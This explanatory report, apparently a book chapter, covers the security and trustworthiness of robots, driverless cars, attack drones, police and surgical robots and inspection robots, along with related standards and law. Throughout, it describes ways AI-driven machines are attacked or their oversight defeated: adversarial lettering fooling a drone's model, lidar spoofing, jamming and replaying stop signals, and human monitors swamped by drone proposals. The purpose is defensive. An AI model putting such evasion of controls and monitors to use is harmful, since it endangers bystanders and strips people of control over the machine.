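An intruder with root access can switch off any monitor that runs on the same computer. Secure boot makes it harder for an intruder's changes to survive a restart. The first program to run sits in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. It checks the signature of the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the driving software. Model signing can extend these checks to the AI model, whose signature is checked last.

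Secure boot can't stop an intruder from exploiting a flaw in genuine, signed software while it is running. After a restart the intruder may have to break in again, unless they have left a program somewhere the checks don't cover. The Unitree Go2 robot dog, for instance, has to run programs written by its owner, which the manufacturer can't sign in advance. Someone with physical access may also be able to make the processor skip the check, as the attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer showed.

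Separated networks limit how far an intruder can get. A gateway between the entertainment system and the brakes can let through requests for the car's speed while blocking brake commands. But the gateway must itself be secure. The Jeep hackers got through because a chip with access to both sides accepted their altered software. Cars can also look for suspicious traffic. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* presents CANShield, which uses neural networks trained to reproduce the signals on a car's internal network. Manipulated signals don't follow the usual relationships, such as that between speed and engine revolutions, so the neural networks reproduce them badly. This can expose an attack, but the car needs another mechanism to respond to the alarm and block it.

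Many robots exchange messages through ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System. Its security features, which are off by default, give each program a certificate and a signed list of the channels on which it may send and receive. A camera program could then publish images but not motor commands, and a stranger's laptop on the same Wi-Fi network could do neither. These features don't protect against an intruder with root access to a computer, who can use the keys of every program on it.

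This leaves the independent emergency stop, with its own wiring to the motors' power or brakes. If the stop is wireless, an attacker could jam the stop command, so the handset should send a regular signal, as described earlier, and the robot should stop when the signal is lost. If the handset sends ten signals a second and the robot stops after three are missing, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels about 45 centimetres before it reacts. Each signal needs authentication and a number that never repeats, or an attacker could record a few signals and replay them after the operator has pressed the button.

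### When stopping is not safe

A machine whose sensors or software can no longer be trusted should enter a minimal risk condition. For a car, this may mean stopping in its lane, pulling over or driving to a car park. The safer of these places are harder to reach because the car needs working perception to get there.

Stopping in the lane is the least demanding response. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared from 50 km/h takes 4.6 seconds and 32 metres to stop. In that time, the accelerometer error from the earlier example would shift its calculated position by only about 10 centimetres. The car could therefore use inertial sensors alone to follow a path planned before the attack, but it couldn't react to someone stepping into that path.

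The greater weakness is that the attacker may want the machine to stop. Robbers could halt a van carrying cash, and someone chasing a robotaxi's passenger only needs to make the car pull over. Every alarm that triggers a stop gives attackers a way to cause one, and a very sensitive alarm is easier to set off. An operator could require a second alarm before the car stops, but a car under real attack would then keep driving for longer.

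Slowing down first is often a good compromise. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier stop-sign example, a car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 5 from 20 km/h. At the lower speed, radar or a short-range sensor could be enough to avoid a collision while the software or a remote assistant works out whether the alarm is genuine. A slow-moving car is also harder to surround than a stopped one.

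A drone can't simply stop in the air. Hovering drains the battery, and both staying in one place and flying home require a reliable position. Landing immediately requires the least information, but descending from 60 metres at 2 metres a second takes 30 seconds. In that time, a wind of 5 metres a second could carry a drone without a position fix about 150 metres sideways.

Operators can prepare for this by choosing routes with known landing places. If there is one every 500 metres, the drone is never more than 250 metres from the nearest, which it can reach in 25 seconds at 10 metres a second. With the same accelerometer error as before, a drone navigating by inertial sensors would miss the landing place by about 3 metres. This assumes that its position estimate was correct when it detected the attack, which it wouldn't be after a slow drift of the kind that passes the Kalman filter's test.

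## What evidence can justify trust in a machine's behaviour

Robotaxi passengers cannot check whether the car's safety monitor has its own sensor or who holds the key that signs its updates. They have to decide how far to trust the car without this information, and even the regulator that licenses it sees only part of it. Trust, which is a person's attitude, can change without any change in the machine's trustworthiness, and vice versa.

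### Over-trust and under-trust

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People who over-trust a machine expect more than it can do, so they misuse it, for instance by reading messages while a driver-assistance system steers. People who under-trust a machine expect less than it can do, so they may reject one that would have protected them. Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches the machine's ability. Trust also has to be specific to the situation, because a car that handles junctions well may handle road works badly.

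People may not lower their trust even after seeing a machine fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way. When the researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, all 26 followed the robot's directions towards an exit they hadn't used. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

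The participants may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger, so the study probably overstates how readily people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire. But it suggests that bystanders are a weak safeguard against a robot that someone has taken over.

IIHS, the research institute of US motor insurers, cited a fatal 2018 Tesla Model X crash as an example of the limits of partial automation and of drivers' readiness to misuse it.

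### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence of trustworthiness for any self-driving car. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, and compares them with its estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

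| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 3 instead of about 58. Three is a small number, but even the top of its 95% confidence range, about 8.8, would be 85% below the human figure.

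The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and corrects for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. This correction raises the human rate by nearly half, but without it Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

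Waymo makes this comparison itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers and data that anyone can download. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provided an outside check in July 2026. The researchers read the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 68% fewer than human drivers had, and there were 81% fewer injury crashes.

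The underlying paper is a preprint. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accept that their judgements are subjective, although at least two of the three had to agree on a case or all three discussed it. They also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Their results help explain the 88 front-to-rear crashes in the table. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them from behind only 40% less often.

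The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco, where IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash. IIHS also used human crash rates for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the densest parts of that area, where people crash more. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

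Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data addresses much of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than for the latest models with modern driver assistance. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it isn't fully independent either.

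*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. Its results fit the large reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes, but this method can't show how often any company's vehicles crash. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for companies other than Waymo, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

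The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers in the cities compared is strong, but the comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow, and combines many versions of the software. It also leaves out harm without a collision, such as when stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by Infobae, warns that summary dashboards can serve as publicity and play down such incidents.

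### The rule of three and 275 million miles

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so far more driving is necessary to measure them. Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which a record with no deaths would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so F = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

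If a fleet has driven 30 million miles without a death, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its death rate is below one per 10 million miles, which is three divided by the miles driven.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used the exact formula to calculate how far a fleet must drive to match human drivers. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

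n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the US. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't demonstrate safety through test driving alone before putting the cars into service.

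Waymo has now driven almost that distance in service, but the calculation requires a record without deaths. *Data*, an article on the news site Tucson.com, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was hit by another car. The calculation includes deaths regardless of who caused them. With one death, the 3 in the calculation becomes 4.74, and the distance needed rises to 435 million miles. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

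Measuring the rate precisely takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 to within 20%. Waymo added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, it would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

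### Why safe miles don't measure resistance to attack

These calculations assume that future miles will resemble past ones. For ordinary hazards this is reasonable, because rain, cyclists and bad drivers don't change their behaviour to exploit a weakness in the software. An attacker does. For attacks, the risk per mile is

chance of an attack × chance that the attack causes a crash

Miles driven without an attack give no evidence of how a car behaves under attack, because a car that always crashes when attacked would have the same record as one that never does.

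Recorded miles are weak evidence of how often attacks will occur, because attacks could be almost unknown for years and then become common within a week of someone publishing an easy method. An attacker can also use a trigger too rare to appear in those miles. Kalra and Paddock named cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but their formula applies only to failures that occur at a steady rate.

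Deliberate attack tests give better evidence on the second factor. If a team attacks a car 30 times under the same conditions and it never crashes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/30, or 10%, on the chance that the attack causes a crash. Another 270 attempts without a crash would lower the bound to 1%. But the bound applies only to that attack against that version of the car, and a real attacker who learns that the attack fails can switch to a different one.

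### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Crash statistics can be part of the evidence, but the argument can also cover events that haven't happened yet. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for the road, and its crash record to check that decision afterwards.

Suppose a company claims that one compromised sensor can't cause a collision. The argument might begin like this:

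| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker who controls one sensor can't change the data from the others | Review of the wiring and software, and break-in attempts by outside testers | A shared component through which the attacker can reach them all |
| The other sensors detect a pedestrian in time to stop | Detection distances measured with each sensor falsified in turn | Shorter distances at night or in rain |
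| The software brakes when only those sensors report the pedestrian | Closed-loop tests with false data from one sensor | A fusion rule that lets the false sensor overrule the others |

With the delay and braking used earlier, a car at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop. If tests with falsified lidar data show that the camera and radar detect pedestrians at 40 metres by day but only 18 metres at night, the second claim fails at night. The company can improve the sensors or limit the car to 40 km/h after dark, when it would need 16 metres to stop. A crash record from years without lidar attacks would not have revealed this problem.

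The main claim is still too broad. A false wall in the lidar data could make the car brake hard, and the driver behind might hit the car. Front-to-rear crashes are already Waymo's most common kind of injury crash. The company would have to narrow its claim to collisions with objects in the car's path, then argue separately that false stops are rare or gentle enough.

A safety case is only as reliable as its assumptions, and the company that writes it usually wants to launch the product. The company may select favourable tests or fail to think of an attack. An outside assessor can reduce selective testing, and perhaps also the risk of missed attacks if the assessor has experience attacking such machines.

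### What standards ask for

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case of this kind. It lists topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment. The company must also choose measurements that would show, once the product is in use, if an assumption in the case is wrong. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular sensor, a test mileage or an acceptable crash rate.

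ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, work out possible attack paths, and rate each by its impact and feasibility. They then decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. The company has to keep looking for new vulnerabilities and respond to incidents for as long as it supports the vehicle. Rating feasibility is the difficult part for AI, because newly published research can show how to carry out an attack with just a printer when it previously required a laboratory.

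ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define what the AI must do, show that their training and test data suit that purpose, and monitor the AI after release. It mainly concerns harm from errors and inadequate performance, so it complements the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 but can't replace it.

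A certificate under such standards usually shows that an assessor found the required processes and documents, but it doesn't prove that an attack will fail. Two companies could follow the same process and build cars that differ greatly in how well they resist adversarial stickers. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish robustness, which belongs to a model, from safety, which belongs to the whole system. They place standards and regulation in a third category, governance, which provides no direct technical assurance of robustness or safety.

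Certificates also go out of date. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a report for two EU bodies, Dede, Hamon and colleagues (2021) recommend repeating security checks throughout an AI component's life, because retraining, updates and manipulated data can all change its behaviour. A company that replaces its perception model every month therefore needs a new assessment each time, at least for the claims that depend on that model.

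### Legal duties in Europe, the United States and China

Europe has the most detailed rules, but no single law covers cars and robots alike.

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies | Main security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles in countries that apply it | New cars in the EU since July 2024 | Manage cyber risks from design to use |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle software updates | New cars in the EU since July 2024 | Protect, check and record updates |
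| EU Machinery Regulation | Industrial robots and other machinery | From 20 January 2027 | Prevent interference from creating danger |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products, but not type-approved cars | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, updates and reporting of flaws |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in listed uses and regulated products | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

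Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, before an authority can approve a vehicle type. The manufacturer must also monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for software updates and a record of which software each approved type uses. Neither regulation sets a minimum rate at which vehicles must withstand lidar spoofing or adversarial stickers.

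The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires robots' control systems not to create a dangerous situation when a malicious outsider interferes with them, as HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026* explains. A warehouse robot whose safety controller keeps a default password would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The regulation applies only to products newly placed on the market, not to robots already in use.

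The Cyber Resilience Act also covers household robots. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. From December 2027, manufacturers must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The law could help with robots like those whose published flaws have no confirmed fix.

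The AI Act's security duties are the furthest from taking effect. These duties require high-risk AI to resist poisoned training data and adversarial examples. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply first to uses listed in the Act itself and later to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Most of the Act's requirements will apply to cars only through the rules for approving vehicles.

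In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets general cybersecurity requirements for them. NHTSA publishes voluntary advice and can demand a recall if a flaw makes a vehicle unsafe, as happened with the Jeep. It also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but since June 2025 its reporting thresholds have excluded many minor ones, as Teoh and colleagues explain. States can add their own conditions, and California requires companies to certify that their driverless cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks in line with industry best practice.

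China doesn't apply the UN regulations but has similar mandatory standards, GB 44495-2024 for vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 for software updates. They have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and in 2028 they will extend to types already approved. The cybersecurity standard includes specific technical tests of the vehicle as well as checks on the manufacturer's processes, so in this respect it requires more direct evidence than Regulation 155.

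### What Cruise didn't tell regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about six metres.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and described the first impact but didn't mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that the staff had meant for the full video to show the dragging, but that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

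On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

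Teoh and colleagues attribute Cruise's loss of public confidence and its closure to the crash, but the omission from Cruise's report made the damage much worse. A regulator who has discovered one serious omission can't tell how many more there are, so correcting the pull-over manoeuvre with a software update couldn't restore confidence in Cruise's other reports.

Nearly all the evidence on driverless cars also depends on company reports. IIHS had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the operators. After a suspected attack, outsiders would depend on the company even more, because it usually holds the sensor recordings and access logs.

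## War, policing, hospitals and infrastructure

Regulators eventually saw what Cruise had left out of its report and could punish the company. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that after a drone strike, outsiders often can't even establish how much a person was involved. Armies, police forces, hospitals and power companies also face different attackers from a robotaxi company, and the time people have to prevent harm varies widely.

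| Machine | Who might interfere | What a wrong action can cost | Time for a person to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | The opposing army | Deaths of civilians or of the army's own soldiers | Seconds, or none without a radio link |
| Police robot | Suspects, organised crime, foreign intelligence | An injury, or a leaked plan for a raid | Seconds for a movement, none for data already sent |
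| Surgical robot | Extortionists, or someone targeting the patient | Injury or death | A second or less |
| Inspection robot | Saboteurs, hostile states | A missed fault, a fire or a power cut | Days for a wrong reading, seconds for a collision |

### What AI does on an attack drone

Pilots steer many small attack drones in Ukraine by live video. They often lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, because jamming is strong near the target and the ground blocks the signal as the drone descends. Onboard AI can take over at this point. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and tracking software similar to a camera drone's steers the drone towards it without the link.

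Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, but it explains why armies want the technology.

In this arrangement, a person still chooses the target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where.

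Even a short loss of contact leaves time for the scene at the target to change. A drone that loses its link 400 metres from the target and flies at 20 metres a second spends 20 seconds without a pilot's control. In that time, someone walking at normal speed covers 28 metres and could reach the marked vehicle. A pilot with a video feed could turn the drone away, but a tracker only keeps the vehicle in view.

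### Misidentification, capture and lost links

When software chooses targets itself, its error rate depends heavily on where it searches. The share of its chosen targets that are genuine is

d × p / ( d × p + f × (1 − p) )

where p is the share of vehicles that are military, d is the share of military vehicles it recognises, and f is the share of civilian vehicles it mistakes for military ones. Suppose d is 95% and f is 2%. Where half the vehicles are military, 98% of the chosen targets are genuine. In a town where only one vehicle in 50 is military, the figure falls to 49%, so about half the targets would be civilian. Good results on a test range therefore say little about a town.

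The opposing army will also try to cause mistakes. In tests by Burbano and colleagues, lettering on an ordinary car made a drone's model mistake it for a police car about nine times in ten. Similar tricks could hide a tank or draw fire onto a lorry.

Capturing a drone makes this easier. A drone that lands without exploding may still contain its model, which gives the opponent white-box access for attacking every drone with the same software. The captured drone may also hold video and its launch position. An army can encrypt this data and load only what one mission needs, but the drone has to decrypt the model to use it.

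Jamming the link between a weapon and its operator prevents a strike if the operator has to approve it first. If the weapon attacks unless the operator objects, the strike can go ahead because the objection doesn't get through. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon, in targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, envisions a shift from the first arrangement towards the second, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

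Monitoring can also fail without jamming. If one person supervises 20 drones and each proposes an attack every five minutes, that person has 15 seconds for each decision.

The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

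### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose latest published version dates from January 2023, is the main US rule on weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them or require a person to approve every strike.

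Developers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get the operator's input. A drone without a link to its operator can't get that input, so it has to break off.

Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles don't need the review.

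The word "appropriate" leaves a lot to the Pentagon's judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has given it near-term deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

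### The UN talks after November 2026

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so armies that use them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Countries have discussed more specific rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers.

In September 2026 an expert group of 128 states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. In November a conference in Geneva decided on the next step. It gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)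 reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity.

More than 100 states wanted a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block one. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules.

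### Whether autonomy can reduce error

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge, so it can wait for a more certain identification before firing. More accurate weapons might also do the same job with fewer explosives.

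Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign warn that autonomous weapons could attack indiscriminately, rely on biased algorithms and weaken accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, and it wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

This dispute is partly about whether machines in fact make fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same situation. No army publishes data that could settle this the way Waymo's crash record does for robotaxis. Bondar's figures cover hits on targets, but a drone can accurately hit the wrong target. A fair comparison would also have to include opponents who try to deceive the machine.

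Two problems with autonomous weapons would remain even with better data. Proportionality requires someone to weigh expected civilian deaths against a military advantage, which is a different task from recognising a tank. And if nobody chose the target, a low error rate does not establish who is responsible for a wrongful death. The case for autonomy is therefore much stronger for shooting down missiles, or for following a vehicle that a pilot has just chosen, than for searching a town for people to attack.

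### What a police robot records and sends

Police use robots to look inside buildings, examine suspected bombs or carry a phone to someone who has barricaded themselves in. An officer usually steers, while AI may help the robot balance and handle obstacles. Police can also use robots to apply force. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot.

The officer can normally stop the robot if it moves wrongly, unless an intruder locks them out, as the flaws in Ghost Robotics' app allowed. Nobody can take back data once it has left the robot. A leaked floor plan or conversation could warn a suspect, and officers might not find out until they were inside the building.

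The most detailed public study of such leaks, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), examined Unitree's G1 by intercepting its outgoing messages before encryption. The G1 sent a status report every five minutes without notifying its user. The reports contained battery condition, joint positions and temperatures, the robot's orientation and a list of running programs. The published sample contains no sound, pictures or maps.

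The study's summary nevertheless lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits. In a shorter paper on the same robot, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge they could not confirm this. The G1 has microphones, a depth camera, a lidar and software for streaming video to the cloud, so it could probably send such data, but the capture doesn't show that it did.

The amount of data is a useful check. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to its main server, or

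187,378 × 8 / 600 = about 2,500 bits a second

A rate of about 2,600 bits a second is far too low for video and lower than an ordinary phone call needs. That rate could easily carry a written transcript of speech, since 150 words a minute come to only about 120 bits a second. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 million bits a second, which is about 400 times as high and can't describe the same ten minutes. Three status reports would account for less than a tenth of the bytes, so most of the traffic remains unexplained.

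Unitree says its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user allows it, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. When connected, they send basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the user's region. Mayoral-Vilches, however, describes the servers as Chinese and found that the robot connected within five seconds of starting. The robot's settings contain one server address for China and another for everywhere else, which fits Unitree's account but doesn't show where the second server is or who can read its data.

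The study rates the G1's security B+ in one place and B in another, and describes it as better than the industry average. Mayoral-Vilches recommends a remedy that his own company develops, as he does in the later CAI study. A police force can use such a robot without first resolving these issues by putting it on a separate network, blocking every connection the job doesn't require and recording what the robot tries to send.

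### Surgical robots with and without a surgeon's hand

With the best-known surgical robots, such as Intuitive's da Vinci, the surgeon decides where to cut. The surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room, and moves two handles. A computer scales these movements down, filters out tremor and moves the instruments. An attacker needs access to the computer or to the link between the console and the robot.

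Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington tested attacks on the network link between operator and robot in *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015). Operators used the Raven II, a research robot, to move small blocks. The attackers made the robot hard to control by delaying, dropping or changing commands. They could also take it over completely, or keep the operator from working by repeatedly triggering its safety stop. The study involved no patients, and the link did not authenticate commands, so the results don't show how secure today's hospital robots are. But the safety stop remains a dilemma, because halting a robot during an operation can itself endanger the patient.

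The communications link matters more when the surgeon is far away. In June 2025 a surgeon in Florida used a robot to remove the prostate of a patient in Angola. If a tool moves at 20 millimetres a second and the picture arrives a quarter of a second late, the tool has moved 5 millimetres before the surgeon sees it. Such an operation needs a second surgeon at the bedside who can take over by hand.

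Other robots carry out part of an operation themselves. AquaBeam, which treats enlarged prostates, removes tissue with a water jet along a contour the surgeon has planned on an ultrasound image. Research systems are more autonomous. In *SRT-H* (2025), Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University describe a robot that clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders outside the body. One model generated written instructions from the camera images, and a second turned them into movements.

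The surgical robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but with so few attempts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 31%. This kind of robot also gives an attacker more to target, such as the training data, the images and the written instructions. If a tool is moving at 10 millimetres a second and the surgeon takes one second to react, it travels another centimetre, which is enough to cut the wrong duct. Fixed limits on where the tool may go protect better than supervision alone, provided they don't depend on the same camera images the robot uses.

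### Inspection robots at power and industrial sites

An inspection robot at an electricity substation walks a set route, photographs gauges and takes thermal images. A neural network reads the gauges and flags joints that are too hot. A person normally has time to check a suspicious reading, because many faults develop over days.

Suppose a hot joint becomes dangerous after ten days, and a robot that inspects it daily misses the fault on 10% of visits. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it on all ten visits is one in ten billion. An intruder who replaces the images of that joint can make the robot miss it every time. A fixed temperature sensor with its own alarm would still detect the fault, so a company that installs robots shouldn't remove such sensors to save money.

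If a drone inspecting a power line from 5 metres away drifts towards the line at 3 metres a second, it will hit it in 1.7 seconds. So the drone needs a distance sensor that doesn't rely on satellite positions.

The robot can also give an attacker a way into the site's network. Mayoral-Vilches ran CAI on the G1, and it mapped Unitree's servers and prepared attacks without carrying them out. A compromised robot inside a power station could search for weaknesses in the same way, so robots there should have no connection to the systems that control the plant.

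### US restrictions by country of origin

The US government increasingly responds to these risks by excluding products based on their origin. For cars, the Connected Vehicle Rule of 2025 restricts wireless and automated driving systems with links to China or Russia. Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* explains that the government fears spying and, for automated driving, remote control of the cars. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and the ban on connectivity hardware with model year 2030.

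Makers can apply for exceptions. The Chinese company Geely controls both Volvo and Polestar, but only Volvo received authorisation, and Engadget found no clear explanation for the difference. Ford had to apply for one for its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026). Congress is considering a stricter law that would limit Chinese ownership, and the House planned to vote on it in the week of 7 December 2026 (Dautermann, *Foley Automotive Update*, 2026).

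On 22 December 2025, the US communications regulator, the FCC, stopped authorising new foreign-made drones and critical drone components. Without authorisation, companies can't import or sell them. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those that count as domestic products, both until 1 January 2027, according to TV Tech's *FCC Exempts Some Drones, Accessories From Import Ban on Foreign-Made UAVs*. Individual approvals followed in March. Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can still sell models the FCC approved earlier. A separate proposal would end imports of some approved models that the FCC calls "military-grade", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

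On 28 July 2026 the FCC extended the ban to new foreign-made mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including humanoids, robot dogs and robot vacuums. The ban doesn't apply to surgical robots or fixed industrial arms. A robot counts as domestic if its maker builds it in the United States and US parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, as Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* explains.

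### The security case and the objections

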